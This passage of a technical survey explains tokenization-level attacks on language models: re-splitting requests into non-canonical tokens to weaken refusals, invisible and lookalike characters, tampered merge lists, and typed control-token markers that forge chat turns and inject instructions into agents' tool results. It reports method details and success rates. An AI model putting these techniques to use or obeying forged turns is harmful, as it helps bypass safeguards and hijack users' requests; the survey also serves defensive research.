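The last column is the best evidence that the tokens cause the failures, because the text stays the same and only its split into tokens changes. Failures fell by 35% to 98% in four of the five models, even though the new split is non-canonical, and therefore unfamiliar, and gives the model more tokens to reproduce. Qwen2.5 treated ट as an unreadable symbol with the usual split but correctly identified it as a Devanagari consonant with the new one.

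The comparison with complete tokens is weaker evidence because Jang and colleagues matched those pairs for training but not for script. The complete-token pairs may therefore have been less strange as text. Strangeness does seem to matter in EXAONE, a model from the South Korean company LG, which still failed on half of the phrases after the new split.

Command-R did slightly worse with the new split. Of its 100 phrases, 81 combined Hebrew and Korean, so Jang and colleagues tested 38 such combinations on Llama 3.1. The new split reduced Llama's failures from 32 to 20, which suggests that the languages don't explain Command-R's result. The researchers mention Command-R's much larger vocabulary as a possible reason but could not confirm it.

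The new split removes both the partial tokens and their unfamiliar pairing, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Testing the same partial tokens next to familiar neighbours would help. GPT-4 can read ordinary Hindi even though its tokenizer often cuts Devanagari letters in two, which suggests that the pairing is important.

Like glitch tokens, improbable bigrams act as triggers by disrupting how a model handles a particular string. These tests don't show that they can steer a model towards a chosen answer. Jang and colleagues add that the pairs are specific to a vocabulary, so someone could identify the model behind an anonymous service by checking which pairs it fails on.

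### Output that is not valid text

Partial tokens also cause trouble in a model's output. A byte sequence is well-formed UTF-8 if it consists entirely of complete characters. Firestone and colleagues prove that any vocabulary with at least one ill-formed token allows ill-formed output. Write V for the vocabulary, V* for all the sequences that can be built from it, and Y* for all well-formed sequences. The proof then needs only one step:

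if a token t is in V but not in Y*, then t is also in V*, as a sequence of length one, so V* is not contained in Y*

A model can therefore produce such a sequence unless other software prevents it. The result applies to byte-fallback tokenizers too, because a single-byte token such as 224 is ill-formed on its own. Firestone and colleagues show that ill-formed output is possible but don't measure how often it occurs.

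Unlike a non-canonical sequence, an ill-formed one does not decode to ordinary text. Software that processes ill-formed bytes has to stop with an error, drop them or substitute a replacement character, usually a question mark in a black diamond. Dropping or replacing them permanently loses information. The Unicode standard strongly discourages dropping them silently, because the text on either side then joins up and may take on a new meaning. According to the standard, this is especially dangerous in text that contains program code, which many models now write.

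Even when the complete output is well-formed, software can damage it by decoding the tokens one at a time:

decode(224 164) + decode(133) ≠ decode(224 164 133)

The left side gives two replacement characters and the right side gives अ. Many applications display a reply while the model is still writing it, so they decode unfinished output. In 2023, a user of Hugging Face's Text Generation Inference, a program for serving models, reported missing and garbled characters caused by this kind of decoding. vLLM, OpenLLM and SGLang had similar bugs. All four fixed the problem in much the same way, by keeping the token IDs and holding back new text until its last character is complete.

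That works for a single continuous reply, but it can't repair text that another program has already cut in the wrong place. If a program decodes the first five tokens of the Rigveda example separately from the other seven, joining the two pieces no longer reproduces the original.

Software that forces a model's output to follow a grammar can fail more severely. The symbol ∀, which means "for all" in logic, has the bytes 226 136 128, and a tokenizer may put the last byte in a separate token. A grammar checker that works with characters can't interpret the first token, even when it correctly begins a permitted symbol. Firestone and colleagues tested SynCode, one such program, by asking a model to answer 100 tweets with one of three emoji. The version that checked characters crashed every time, so a simple request for an emoji was enough to cause the failure without a special trigger. After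 they rewrote it to check bytes, it never crashed, and the model chose the right emoji 62% of the time.

### Characters that people cannot see or tell apart

An attacker can also change the tokens by changing the text in a way that readers won't notice. The zero-width space, for instance, marks where a line may break but is invisible. Homoglyphs are characters that look alike, such as the Latin e and the Cyrillic е. Other characters have variant forms. Unicode can store é as one character or as an e followed by a separate accent, and it has wide versions of Latin letters for use alongside Chinese and Japanese.

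With a token for each byte value added, the toy vocabulary from the first section shows how one such change affects the tokens.

| Text that looks like "then" | Tokens | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Plain letters | then | 1 |
| Zero-width space after the t | t + 226 + 128 + 139 + hen | 5 |
| Cyrillic е for the Latin e | t + h + 208 + 181 + n | 5 |

The zero-width space separates "t" from "hen", so the merge rule that joins them can't apply. The Cyrillic letter blocks every merge in this word, because they all start from "e" + "n". A real tokenizer often has a single token for a common Cyrillic letter, but the letter still splits the word around it.

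These sequences are canonical for the altered text, so anyone who can type or paste text can send them. Firestone and colleagues suggest that lookalike strings could therefore imitate attacks that otherwise require control over token IDs, but they don't test this. The two methods aren't equivalent, because inserting or replacing a character also changes the text the model receives. If the model makes an error, the cause could be the unfamiliar split or the foreign character. Changing only the split avoids this ambiguity.

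### From translation systems to text messages

Researchers began testing the effect of such characters on machine learning well before ChatGPT. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 zero-width characters that an attacker could insert, and describes itself as the first work to study them in this context. A few months later, *Bad Characters* (Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues, 2021) examined four kinds of change in eight models and commercial services: invisible characters, homoglyphs, control characters that display text in a different order from how it is stored, and backspaces that hide the preceding character. *What You See Is Not Always What You Get* (2024) applied the same four kinds of change to code given to GPT models.

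Boucher and colleagues searched for the best places to make these changes, using a program that needed only the model's output, not its gradients. It started with 32 random sets of changes to a sentence, then repeatedly combined and altered them and kept the more effective ones, for up to ten rounds. With five changes per sentence, the most successful kind of change produced a chosen label in 80.0% of attempts on an entailment model with three labels, where a third would have succeeded without any change. On a model that sorts text into six emotions, the best rate was 79.2%, compared with a sixth without any change.

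These attacks steer the output, but they aren't universal triggers, because the program searched anew for every sentence. The search took 51 seconds on average for the entailment model and over seven minutes for a translation model. The attacks did transfer to some extent, as altered sentences built to disrupt Google Translate also reduced the quality of Microsoft's translations, and vice versa, although Boucher and colleagues tried only 20 sentences because of the cost.

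Invisible characters had no effect on three of the models, including the one for emotions. Boucher and colleagues suspect that the tokenizers discarded these characters or that the models had learned during training to handle them. So an invisible character is a threat only if the tokenizer passes it on and the model handles it badly.

The success rates from 2021 are a poor guide to current chat models. Many older vocabularies had a single "unknown" token for everything they lacked, and Boucher and colleagues expected most invisible characters to become that token. A tokenizer with all 256 bytes doesn't need an unknown token. It represents a zero-width space exactly, and a model trained on large amounts of web text has probably seen many zero-width spaces. The models in the 2021 tests were also much smaller, and each was trained for one task.

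More recently, *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reported that messages containing invisible characters or homoglyphs arrived intact over SMS and its successor, RCS, and looked normal on Android phones and iPhones. It also found that such characters can still mislead spam filters, but a spam filter has a much narrower task than a chat model, so this is only weak evidence of how a chat model would respond. Backspaces are harder to deliver because most programs don't copy deleted text to the clipboard, so an attacker would usually have to submit them directly.

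### What normalisation removes, and what it damages

Unicode normalisation converts different ways of writing the same character into one standard form. A developer can apply it before the tokenizer so that equivalent texts give the same tokens. Two common forms are NFC, which combines a letter and a separate accent into a single character where one exists, and NFKC, which also replaces many variant characters with plain ones.

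| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e followed by a separate accent | é | é |
| Wide letter Ａ | Ａ | A |
| x² | x² | x2 |
| Zero-width space | unchanged | unchanged |
| Cyrillic е | unchanged | unchanged |

Neither form removes the zero-width space or replaces the Cyrillic е with the Latin e, and these are the two kinds of character that attackers use most readily. The zero-width space is not a variant of any other character, and the Cyrillic and Latin letters are distinct even though they look alike.

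NFKC can also change the meaning of legitimate text. It turns 2⁵ into 25, a serious error in a mathematics problem, and replaces ℝ, the symbol for the real numbers, with an ordinary R. NFC is much safer, but it replaces some rare variants of Chinese characters, including a few that occur in Japanese names. After either conversion, the model has no record of which form the user typed, so it can't answer questions about the difference or copy the original exactly.

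Removing invisible characters requires a separate step. Boucher and colleagues consider removal acceptable for many applications, but some languages need these characters. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner to keep two letters from connecting, and without it many common verb forms are misspelled. A related character, the zero-width joiner, combines several emoji into one. The emoji for a woman astronaut consists of a woman, a joiner and a rocket, so removing the joiner leaves a separate woman and rocket.

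Homoglyphs are the hardest to remove. The Unicode Consortium publishes a list of easily confused characters, but replacing every Cyrillic letter with its Latin lookalike would ruin Russian text. The Russian word сор ("litter"), for example, would become the English word "cop". A filter could look for words that mix scripts, but it would miss "cop" written entirely in Cyrillic letters, which is identical to the Russian word.

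Boucher and colleagues also tried a method that needs no list. They turned each altered sentence into an image and used optical character recognition to read it back as text, so the translation model received only what a person would see. This stopped every attack based on invisible characters, reordering or backspaces, and most of those based on homoglyphs. But the software also made mistakes on unaltered sentences, which lowered the model's translation score on them by 6.2%.

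## The same text split into different tokens

A caller who can submit token IDs directly can split the same text into different tokens. If the model then behaves differently, the new split caused the change.

### Counting splits and measuring distance

Let N(i) be the number of ways to split the first i characters of a text. The last token of any such split has to end at character i, so

N(i) = sum of N(i − length of v) over all tokens v that end at character i

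with N(0) = 1. Take the string "tenthen" and the toy vocabulary from the first section (e, h, n, t, en, hen, then, ten). The count is 1 after "t" and after "te". It rises to 3 at "ten", which can be ten, t + en or t + e + n, and stays there for the next three letters. At the final n it jumps to 12, because four different tokens (n, en, hen and then) can end there and each leaves 3 ways to split the rest. Every further "then" multiplies the total by four, so the growth is exponential.

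Geh and colleagues store this calculation as a diagram with a node for each position in the text and an arrow for each token that fits between two positions. Each path from start to end is one way to split the text. A program can use the diagram to sample random splits without listing them all.

They define the distance of a split from the canonical one as the number of tokens that have to be inserted to get from one to the other. Removing tokens costs nothing. The canonical split of "tenthen" is ten + then, and the other eleven lie at these distances:

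| Distance | Number of splits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | ten + then |
| 2 | 2 | t + en + then |
| 3 | 2 | t + e + n + then |
| 4 | 2 | t + en + t + hen |
| 5 | 2 | t + en + t + h + en |
| 6 | 2 | t + e + n + t + h + en |
| 7 | 1 | t + e + n + t + h + e + n |

No split has a distance of 1, because dividing a token always creates at least two new ones. The distance cannot exceed the number of characters. Most splits of real text have a distance of about half that number.

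### How well models cope

In theory, a model's behaviour on a non-canonical split is undefined. *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models* (Phan, Havasi et al., 2024) considers an ideal model that has learned the probabilities of its training data exactly. All of that data is canonical, so the model gives any non-canonical sequence a probability of zero. The probability of the next token is the probability of the extended sequence divided by that of the sequence so far, which is zero when the split is non-canonical.

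Zheng and colleagues measured how well real models generalise beyond their training data. They tested three instruction-tuned models on 20 benchmarks, 11 with multiple-choice questions and 9 with written answers. Their random splits divide the canonical tokens further but never join characters from different tokens, and their character-level splits give each character its own token. The table shows the percentage of its original performance that each model kept, averaged over the benchmarks.

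| Model | Random split | Character-level split |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct | 93.4 | 90.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 87.7 | 79.4 |
| OLMo-2-7B-Instruct | 73.1 | 62.0 |

On school mathematics problems, for example, random splits lowered Qwen's accuracy from 87.3% to 81.2% and OLMo's from 73.9% to 50.8%. The more accurate a model was with canonical input, the less accuracy it lost. Finer splits generally lowered accuracy more.

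These percentages make the weaker models look somewhat better than they are, because guessing gets some multiple-choice questions right. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions that mostly have four options, OLMo fell from 77.0% to 39.6%, which is 51% of its original accuracy. Guessing would score about 25%, so OLMo kept only 28% of its original lead over guessing.

A different split can also improve a model's accuracy. When Zheng and colleagues split code into single characters, Llama picked the right description of a program 82.9% of the time, up from 68.6%. Llama's tokenizer cuts long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100 + 000 + 0. Grouping the digits from the right, as people do, raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%. Some users therefore have a legitimate reason to choose their own splits.

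The evidence that models handle random splits well comes largely from English. In *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, Ghosh and Jyothi (2026) tested models on six tasks in 27 languages. Random splits lowered performance by an average of 23.8% in Llama-3.1-8B, 11.4% in Qwen3-8B and 9.9% in Gemma-3-12B. Llama's loss is about twice what Zheng and colleagues found for the same model, although the tasks differ and Ghosh and Jyothi drew from all possible splits, including ones that cross canonical token boundaries. In their tests too, performance held up comparatively well in English, and it fell more in languages whose words the tokenizer already cuts into many pieces.

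Longer input is not the main reason for the losses. Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one task using only splits within 5% of the canonical length, and most of the loss remained.

### Where the robustness comes from

To see when models gain this ability, Zheng and colleagues tested OLMo 2 and Llama 3 models from different training stages on requests split into single-character tokens. The base models, which had only been pretrained, produced replies such as "I aam glade tio hear". At best, 32% of their words appeared in a list of 10,000 common English words. Supervised fine-tuning brought most of the improvement, and preference training added little.

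To see which part of fine-tuning mattered, they trained a small Llama base model several times, changing one thing each time. With the normal procedure, 79% of the words in its replies were on the list. A plain "Question" and "Answer" format worked as well as the chat template. Without any markers between request and response, the share fell to 7%. It was 18% when they kept the markers but cut ordinary responses in two and used the first half as the request. The model evidently has to learn that the request and the reply are separate turns with different writers.

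Base models can already read unfamiliar splits. When asked to repeat a re-split word, the Llama 3.1 base model succeeded 90.8% of the time and the instruction-trained version 92.0%. Both did little better than chance at telling a re-split word from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues conclude that both models understand the word but perceive it as misspelled. The base model continues a re-split request in the same style and soon writes nonsense, whereas fine-tuning teaches a model to answer fluently whatever the request looks like.

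### Meaning fades while refusals weaken

A model that understands a request split into different tokens may still fail to refuse it when it should. Geh and colleagues examined understanding and refusal separately on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, with 1, 2 and 7 billion parameters respectively.

To test comprehension, they wrote 15 multiple-choice questions, such as how many eggs make a dozen, and sampled 128 splits of each at every distance. Accuracy declined smoothly as the distance grew. To test refusals, they sampled 16 splits of one harmful request at every distance, with 32 replies to each split. They scored the replies with StrongREJECT, which gives 0 to a refusal or a useless answer and up to 1 to a specific answer that fulfills the request.

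The canonical split tended to have the lowest score. With Llama 3, the score rose with distance from the canonical split and then fell, which Geh and colleagues attribute to the gradual loss of meaning. With OLMo 2, which retained the meaning better, the score seemed to keep rising. Garbling the request would not alone explain the rise, because StrongREJECT gives irrelevant replies a score close to 0. But these curves come from a single request, so their exact shape may not be typical.

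### Searching for a split

Random splits are an inefficient way to find the weak points, so Geh and colleagues also used a greedy search. As in GCG, the target is the opening of a compliant reply. At each step, the search evaluates every split at distance 2 from the current one and keeps the one that makes the target most likely. In the toy example, the candidates from ten + then are t + en + then and ten + t + hen. The search needs the model's output probabilities but not its gradients.

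The number of candidates grows at most with the square of the number of tokens, so each step requires a manageable amount of computation. Geh and colleagues prove that steps of this size can lead from any split to any other. A greedy search can still miss the best split, and finding it exactly is probably infeasible for long texts.

The table gives average StrongREJECT scores on AdvBench, the collection of harmful requests that Zou and colleagues published with GCG. The last row is for both methods combined, with the GCG suffix attached to the re-split request.

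| Input | Llama3 | Gemma2 | OLMo2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical text | .023 | .020 | .015 |
| GCG suffix | .073 | .170 | .044 |
| Re-split request | .275 | .150 | .214 |
| Re-split request and GCG suffix | .113 | .167 | .236 |

Re-splitting clearly beat GCG on Llama3 and OLMo2, both on AdvBench and on two other collections of requests. On Gemma2, GCG was slightly better on AdvBench and far better on one of the other collections (.385 against .104). Geh and colleagues ran GCG for 100 steps, compared with 500 in the original experiments. Its loss was usually low by step 100, but a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

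Re-splitting was the best single method only on Llama3, where its average score was still well below 1. Two other methods, which rewrite the prompt around the request, scored higher on some other models, with one reaching .429 on Gemma2 and the other .447 on OLMo2.

Combining re-splitting with other attacks gave mixed results. Adding the GCG suffix to a re-split request lowered the score on Llama3 from .275 to .113, made little difference on Gemma2 and raised the score slightly on OLMo2. The largest gain was on OLMo2, where AutoDAN, which evolves text to place around the request, scored .239 alone and .670 with re-splitting. On Gemma2, the same combination scored .390, less than AutoDAN alone.

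Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama3's training may have included known attacks, which would make the model more likely to refuse when one is added. Another possible explanation is that they reused splits the search had found for the request alone, and these may work badly once other text surrounds the request. Searching over the complete prompt would help decide between these explanations.

The paper also reports that re-splitting made harmful requests somewhat harder for separate safety classifiers to detect.

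A split found by this search is specific to one request and one vocabulary, so, unlike with a universal trigger, an attacker has to search again for each request. But many random splits of the same request weakened the refusal without any search, which suggests a broader weakness.

### Does refusal training cover too few splits?

Geh and colleagues attribute their results to the difference in scale between pretraining and refusal training. Pretraining uses so much text that the model learns to connect a word's meaning with many of its possible splits, even though it sees only canonical ones. Refusal training uses far less data, so its effect stays closer to the canonical split. As a result, the model can understand a re-split request that it has not learned to refuse.

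The evidence for the claim about pretraining is good, because the base model that repeated 90.8% of re-split words had only been pretrained. Zheng and colleagues also cite a plausible mechanism from earlier research. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps " dictionary" whole but splits " dictionaries" into " diction" + "aries". The two words share no tokens, so learning how tokens are spelled helps a model connect them.

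The claim about refusal training is harder to support. Supervised fine-tuning also uses a small amount of canonically split text, but the fluency it teaches carries over to unfamiliar splits, so a small amount of data is not enough to explain why refusals don't. Fluency may depend mainly on recognising whose turn it is, and the turn markers stay intact when someone re-splits only the request. That re-splitting does change the tokens a model needs to recognise what the request asks for, which it must do to refuse. This explanation fits the experiments with and without turn markers, but they didn't involve refusals.

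Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing coverage directly in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. They fine-tuned a Llama model with about a billion parameters on questions about the letters in words, using either canonical splits or a varied sample of splits. After canonical fine-tuning, the model answered 94.0% of canonical questions correctly and 64.2% of randomly split ones. When they used a search like that of Geh and colleagues to look for the most damaging split of each question, accuracy fell to 6.1%. Under the same search, accuracy fell only to 69.6% with the best of their varied training schemes.

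The model's pretraining was the same in both cases, so the difference came from the splits covered in fine-tuning. This supports the explanation for question answering, but not for refusals. Questions about letters are also a special case, since finer splits expose the letters. With some of the varied schemes, the model did better on random splits than on canonical ones.

The same experiment helps reconcile the two main findings about non-canonical input. Zheng and colleagues sampled splits at random and found modest losses, whereas Geh and colleagues searched for splits with a particular effect. Steger and colleagues did both with one model and got 64.2% with random splits and 6.1% with searched ones, so good average performance is evidently a poor guide to the worst case.

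Ghosh and Jyothi also trained on varied splits, but with much less success. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 1,116 English science questions, each in up to 30 versions. Their most effective scheme raised accuracy from 71.8% to 74.8% on random splits and from 78.3% to 81.8% on canonical input. The relative loss from re-splitting was 8.5% before training and 8.6% after. The model became better at the task but no less sensitive to the split, although the abstract calls this an effective mitigation. Steger and colleagues used about 10,000 questions and tested on the same narrow task, which may be why their result was much stronger.

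Two other papers provide indirect evidence. *Breaking Safety at the Token Boundary* (2026), which studies altered text rather than re-split text, found no deliberately fragmented prompts in three safety-training datasets, but retraining did not close the gap selectively. *The Tokens Remember* (2026) argues that non-canonical splits can also bypass knowledge editing and unlearning, which change or remove what a model knows after pretraining. One would expect this if later, smaller changes to a model generally stay close to the canonical split.

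The explanation is plausible but unproven. A direct test would give two copies of one base model the same refusal training, one with canonical splits and the other with varied splits, and then search for splits that weaken each copy's refusals.

### Why the attacker needs token IDs

An attacker who can send only text can't use these alternative splits, because the service's tokenizer restores the canonical one. On AdvBench, the scores would return to those in the first row of the table, between .015 and .023. Geh and colleagues acknowledge that their attack doesn't work on services that accept only text. The attack also needs output probabilities, which many commercial services restrict.

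The round-trip test that suffix searches use to discard unusable candidates would reject every non-canonical split. If an attacker sent the combined prompt from the last row of the table as text, a canonical suffix could keep its tokens, but the request would revert to its canonical split.

People who run a model themselves can supply token IDs. Yang and colleagues did this to control exactly how each defence encoded the prompts. Geh and colleagues also assume this access in their experiment on prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in someone else's prompt. In the experiment, the attacker intercepts the user's canonically tokenized request and appends their own tokens.

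A service that does accept token IDs can protect itself by converting them to text and back before the model sees them.

Geh and colleagues say that this solves the problem completely only if the tokenizer is bijective, meaning that each token sequence has its own text and vice versa. But some vocabularies contain several tokens for the same string. In Gemma2, for example, the IDs 330 and 235317 both stand for "q". Geh and colleagues count 8,381 such pairs in Gemma2, 121,995 in OLMo2 and 309,862 in Llama3.

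These duplicate IDs don't weaken re-encoding as a defence, because the encoder always returns the same sequence for the same text. If an attacker sends 330 for "q", the service decodes it and encodes "q" with its usual ID, whichever ID that is. Even without duplicates, no BPE tokenizer is bijective, because different token sequences can decode to the same word. Re-encoding discards the caller's choice between those sequences, and it discards the choice between duplicate IDs in the same way.

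The large counts are probably misleading as well. A group of n tokens with the same string forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 788 tokens would be enough to produce 310,078 pairs. Many of the 1,224 partial tokens in Llama 3.1's vocabulary become the same replacement symbol when decoded one at a time, but their bytes differ, so they are not true duplicates. The pair in Gemma2 looks more like a true duplicate and probably consists of an ordinary token and the single-byte token for the same letter.

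Re-encoding gives legitimate users less control over tokenization. It would undo the right-aligned digits that helped Llama with arithmetic, and Geh and colleagues note that some customers need token-level access for fine-tuning or computing embeddings. It also has to be applied to each message as a whole, because characters can merge where two separately encoded pieces meet.

Re-encoding does not stop attackers who run an open-weight model themselves, because they can skip that step. It also does not stop attackers who break up words with invisible or lookalike characters.

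### Altered merge lists

Someone who can edit the tokenizer's files can make ordinary text reach the model in non-canonical form for every user. Suppose an insider deletes the second rule of the toy tokenizer, which joins h and en. The tokenizer can no longer build "hen", so it can't build "then" from t + hen. Anyone who types "then" now sends the model t + h + en, a sequence it never received in training.

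Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, tested such changes on Qwen-2-7B-Instruct, whose vocabulary has about 151,600 tokens. They deleted 149,802 merge rules, applied the rules in random order, or split all text into characters. They also tried two encoders that need no merge list. One works from left to right, taking the longest token that fits at each step, and the other finds the split with the fewest tokens.

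The table shows accuracy on science questions, the quality of translations from Czech as measured by overlap with a reference translation (BLEU, out of 100), and how closely the model's continuations of scientific texts resemble human writing (MAUVE, from 0 to 1).

| Encoding | Science questions | Translation | Continuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | .869 | 18.4 | .904 |
| Most rules deleted | .860 | 5.3 | .170 |
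| Rules in random order | .853 | 3.5 | .245 |
| Single characters | .860 | 5.2 | .399 |
| Longest token first | .903 | 12.8 | .985 |
| Fewest tokens | .863 | 13.0 | .927 |

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed, so a simple benchmark could miss the sabotage. Longer output was much worse, often with stray spaces between characters. Zheng and colleagues saw similar behavior in base models. Even after instruction training, a model that has to continue a text seems to copy the apparent misspellings.

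The encoders without a merge list did much less harm, although the drop in translation quality was not negligible. They also stayed closer to the canonical split. On the scientific texts, the edit distance between the left-to-right encoder's tokens and the canonical ones was 17% of the maximum, compared with 96% for the shuffled rules. Sawada and Goyal recommend these encoders because a published merge list can reveal information about the tokenizer's training data.

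Re-encoding doesn't protect against an altered merge list, because the service would re-encode with the altered tokenizer. The resulting tokens pass the round-trip test even though they are non-canonical for the tokenizer the model was trained with. Sawada and Goyal didn't test refusals. Geh and colleagues' results with random splits suggest that refusals could weaken, but editing general merge rules gives an insider much less control over any particular request than a search gives an attacker.

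Software changes made without malicious intent can have similar effects. Ghosh and Jyothi point out that pruning a vocabulary or adapting it to a new language after pretraining also changes how the model receives familiar text. *AdversariaLLM* reports that fixing errors in research code, such as misplaced spaces and wrong end-of-turn tokens, raised the measured success of attacks by up to 28% on some models.

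A model can also produce non-canonical tokens. *FragToken* (2026) describes an attack that fine-tunes a model to split its answers into more tokens than necessary. The text looks normal and the prompt needs no trigger, but the extra tokens make the model more expensive to run.

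## Control tokens and the chat template

Re-encoding a prompt restores the canonical split of ordinary words. But the canonical encoding of a control token's written form is usually the control token itself, so a text-only attacker can insert one into a prompt by typing it.

Suppose we add two tokens to the toy vocabulary. Token 8 is an ordinary token for "#", and token 9 is a control token that opens a user's turn and is written as "#then#". The string "ten#then#hen" can now reach the model in two ways.

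| How the software treats "#then#" | Token IDs |
|---|---|
| As a control token | 7, 9, 5 |
| As ordinary text | 7, 8, 6, 8, 5 |

Both sequences decode to the same string, so a person who reads the prompt can't tell which one the model received.

A shop might use a model with this marker to summarise customer reviews. One review praises a kettle and continues with "#then#" and the words "Answer in rhyme". If the shop's software turns the marker into ID 9, the model receives a second user turn that asks for rhyme and begins with the same ID as the turns the software opens.

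### The lookup that runs before BPE

Software usually fills in the chat template as text and then encodes the whole prompt at once, so it encodes a marker inside a message the same way as one in the template. Yang and colleagues explain that common tokenizers keep such markers in a table of added tokens and check this table before starting BPE. In the example, the tokenizer finds "#then#" in the table, outputs ID 9, and leaves only "ten" and "hen" for the merge rules.

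Willison (2024), in *SQL injection-like attack on LLMs with special tokens*, quotes the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy comparing special-token attacks to SQL injection, in which a website treats text typed into a form as part of a database command. In both attacks, data and commands share one channel. Ding (2025), in *Token Injection Crashing LLM Inference With Special Tokens*, describes a single text-only request that crashed Ollama, a program for running models locally, because the text contained markers reserved for images.

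The usual remedy is a flag called split_special_tokens, which makes the tokenizer encode control strings as ordinary text. Hugging Face added it to its software in August 2023. Willison shows that with the flag on, one marker of Microsoft's Phi-3 becomes six ordinary tokens instead of a single control token. He hoped the function that fills in chat templates would handle this automatically, but asked for confirmation.

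Yang and colleagues audited 256 tokenizers from the 400 most downloaded text-generation models on a public hub, leaving out those without a chat template and those that would not load safely. In all 256, text in a user message could produce a control token that the template uses, and in 99.6% this also worked through the template function. With the flag switched on, 56.6% were still vulnerable.

The flag misses some markers because it applies only to tokens labelled "special". Each entry in the table has a setting for this label, which defaults to False according to Hugging Face's *Added Tokens* documentation. If a developer adds a marker without changing the setting, the tokenizer still converts its written form into the token when the flag is on. In Qwen3.8-27B, six of the eight control tokens in the template lack the label. The flag most often misses the markers around tool calls, tool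 results and the model's reasoning. These markers matter most for agents, which are models that use tools and read text from outside sources.

The share varies by developer. The flag left 84.7% of the 59 Qwen tokenizers vulnerable, but none of those from Meta, Google or OpenAI. Many models on the hub are variants that share a tokenizer, so popular families are counted many times. Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Same Bytes, Different Authority*, avoided this by grouping 400 popular chat models into 67 distinct configurations. In 33 of these, the flag missed at least one tool or reasoning marker that an attacker could place in a message. These 33 configurations covered 64% of the 400 models.

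### Nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues propose a different remedy, nameless tokenization, in which control tokens keep their IDs and embeddings but have no written form that the encoder recognises. They copy the tokenizer and empty the copy's table of added tokens. The software then fills in the template with a placeholder for each message, so that any markers in the result come from the template. It inserts the IDs of those markers directly and encodes everything else, including the messages, with the copy.

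With E for the encoder that handles messages and C for the set of control tokens, the method guarantees that

E(t) ∩ C = ∅ for every text t

With nameless tokenization, no message can produce a control token. The guarantee doesn't depend on a list of forbidden strings, so an attacker gains nothing by varying the spelling or using the Unicode variants described earlier. Of the 16,415 altered control strings Yang and colleagues tried, 27.3% still produced a control token with the standard tokenizer, 5.1% with the flag, and none with nameless tokenization.

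On prompts without an attack, the method produced the same token IDs as the standard tokenizer. It also made the models better at handling text about control tokens, such as server logs. When Yang and colleagues asked them to copy, count or redact the markers in such text, the method raised accuracy from 8.5% to 59.9%. Deleting the markers from messages, as some filters do, lowered accuracy to 2.2%.

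The guarantee requires that only the table can produce a control token's ID. Zhan and colleagues found an exception in the open model Kimi-K2, whose ordinary vocabulary includes five tool markers. For such tokenizers, they choose the shortest way to split a text that uses no control tokens.

Later software can also undo the protection. If a server stores the prompt as text and encodes it again in the standard way, the harmless sequence 7, 8, 6, 8, 5 becomes 7, 9, 5. Re-encoding, which defends against non-canonical splits, would therefore restore the forged marker unless it also handled messages separately from the template.

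### Appearance and ID

A message with no control tokens can still contain their written forms as ordinary text, which may also influence the model. To separate the effect of the tokens from that of the text, Yang and colleagues gave five models 296 ordinary tasks, such as judging whether a film review was positive, and added an instruction to output a harmless code instead. The instruction appeared alone, after a forged turn boundary encoded as ordinary text, or after the same boundary encoded with real control tokens. The table shows the percentage of replies that contained the code.

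| Model | No marker | Marker as text | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8 | 99.0 | 99.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0 | 67.2 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9 | 98.0 | 100.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Average | 62.4 | 92.8 | 99.9 |

On average, text that looked like the marker raised the success rate by 30.4 points, and using the marker's token ID raised it by another 7.1. Misspelled markers succeeded 93.0% of the time, as often as correctly spelled ones encoded as ordinary tokens, so apparently anything that looked like a turn boundary was enough.

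The 7.1-point figure is a poor measure of what control tokens can do. Nearly all of it comes from Ministral. The other four models followed the instruction at least 98% of the time when the marker was ordinary text, which left almost no room for improvement. When the instruction was worded differently, the average rate of following it was 92.0% with ordinary text and 90.8% with control tokens.

A harder test added a warning to the system message, saying that the user's message was data and that the model should ignore any instructions in it.

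| Model, with warning | No marker | Marker as text | Control token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.0 | 2.4 | 8.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.1 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Ministral-3-8B | 0.0 | 23.3 | 99.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.2 | 41.2 | 45.9 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.0 | 100.0 | 98.3 |
| Average | 33.7 | 43.4 | 69.9 |

With the warning, the ID added 26.5 points on average and the appearance only 9.7. For Llama and Ministral, the warning stopped almost every plain instruction, but a forged turn with real control tokens still succeeded nearly every time. The abstract's claim that the ID carries most of a forged turn's effect holds for the average and for Ministral, but in Llama the appearance contributed about as much as the ID. The warning had no effect on gpt-oss-20b, and Qwen followed the instruction less often when a marker came before it.

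Removing control tokens also lowered the success rate of forged tool results, from 33.1% to 7.4% without the warning. Only two of the models have a separate tool role in their templates, and the whole drop came from Qwen, where the rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5% without the warning and from 53.4% to 0.7% with it. Yang and colleagues suggest that a model has no basis for relying on a tool result unless control tokens mark it as one.

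However, the average success rate of forged system turns rose from 46.9% to 68.0% without control tokens. It increased in three models, most of all in Llama (from 25.7% to 90.9%), but fell from 100% to 71.3% in Qwen. Yang and colleagues point out that the forged text now stays inside the live user turn, which may make the model more likely to follow it. Attacks therefore don't necessarily become less successful, even though nameless tokenization guarantees that messages can't produce control tokens.

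### Forged markers in agents

Zhan and colleagues found that the ID had a much larger effect in most of the agents they tested. They used InjecAgent, a collection of simulated cases in which a model reads a tool result containing a hidden instruction. The attack succeeds if the model calls the tool the attacker named. The hidden text closed the tool result and opened a false system turn, using markers encoded either as control tokens or as ordinary text.

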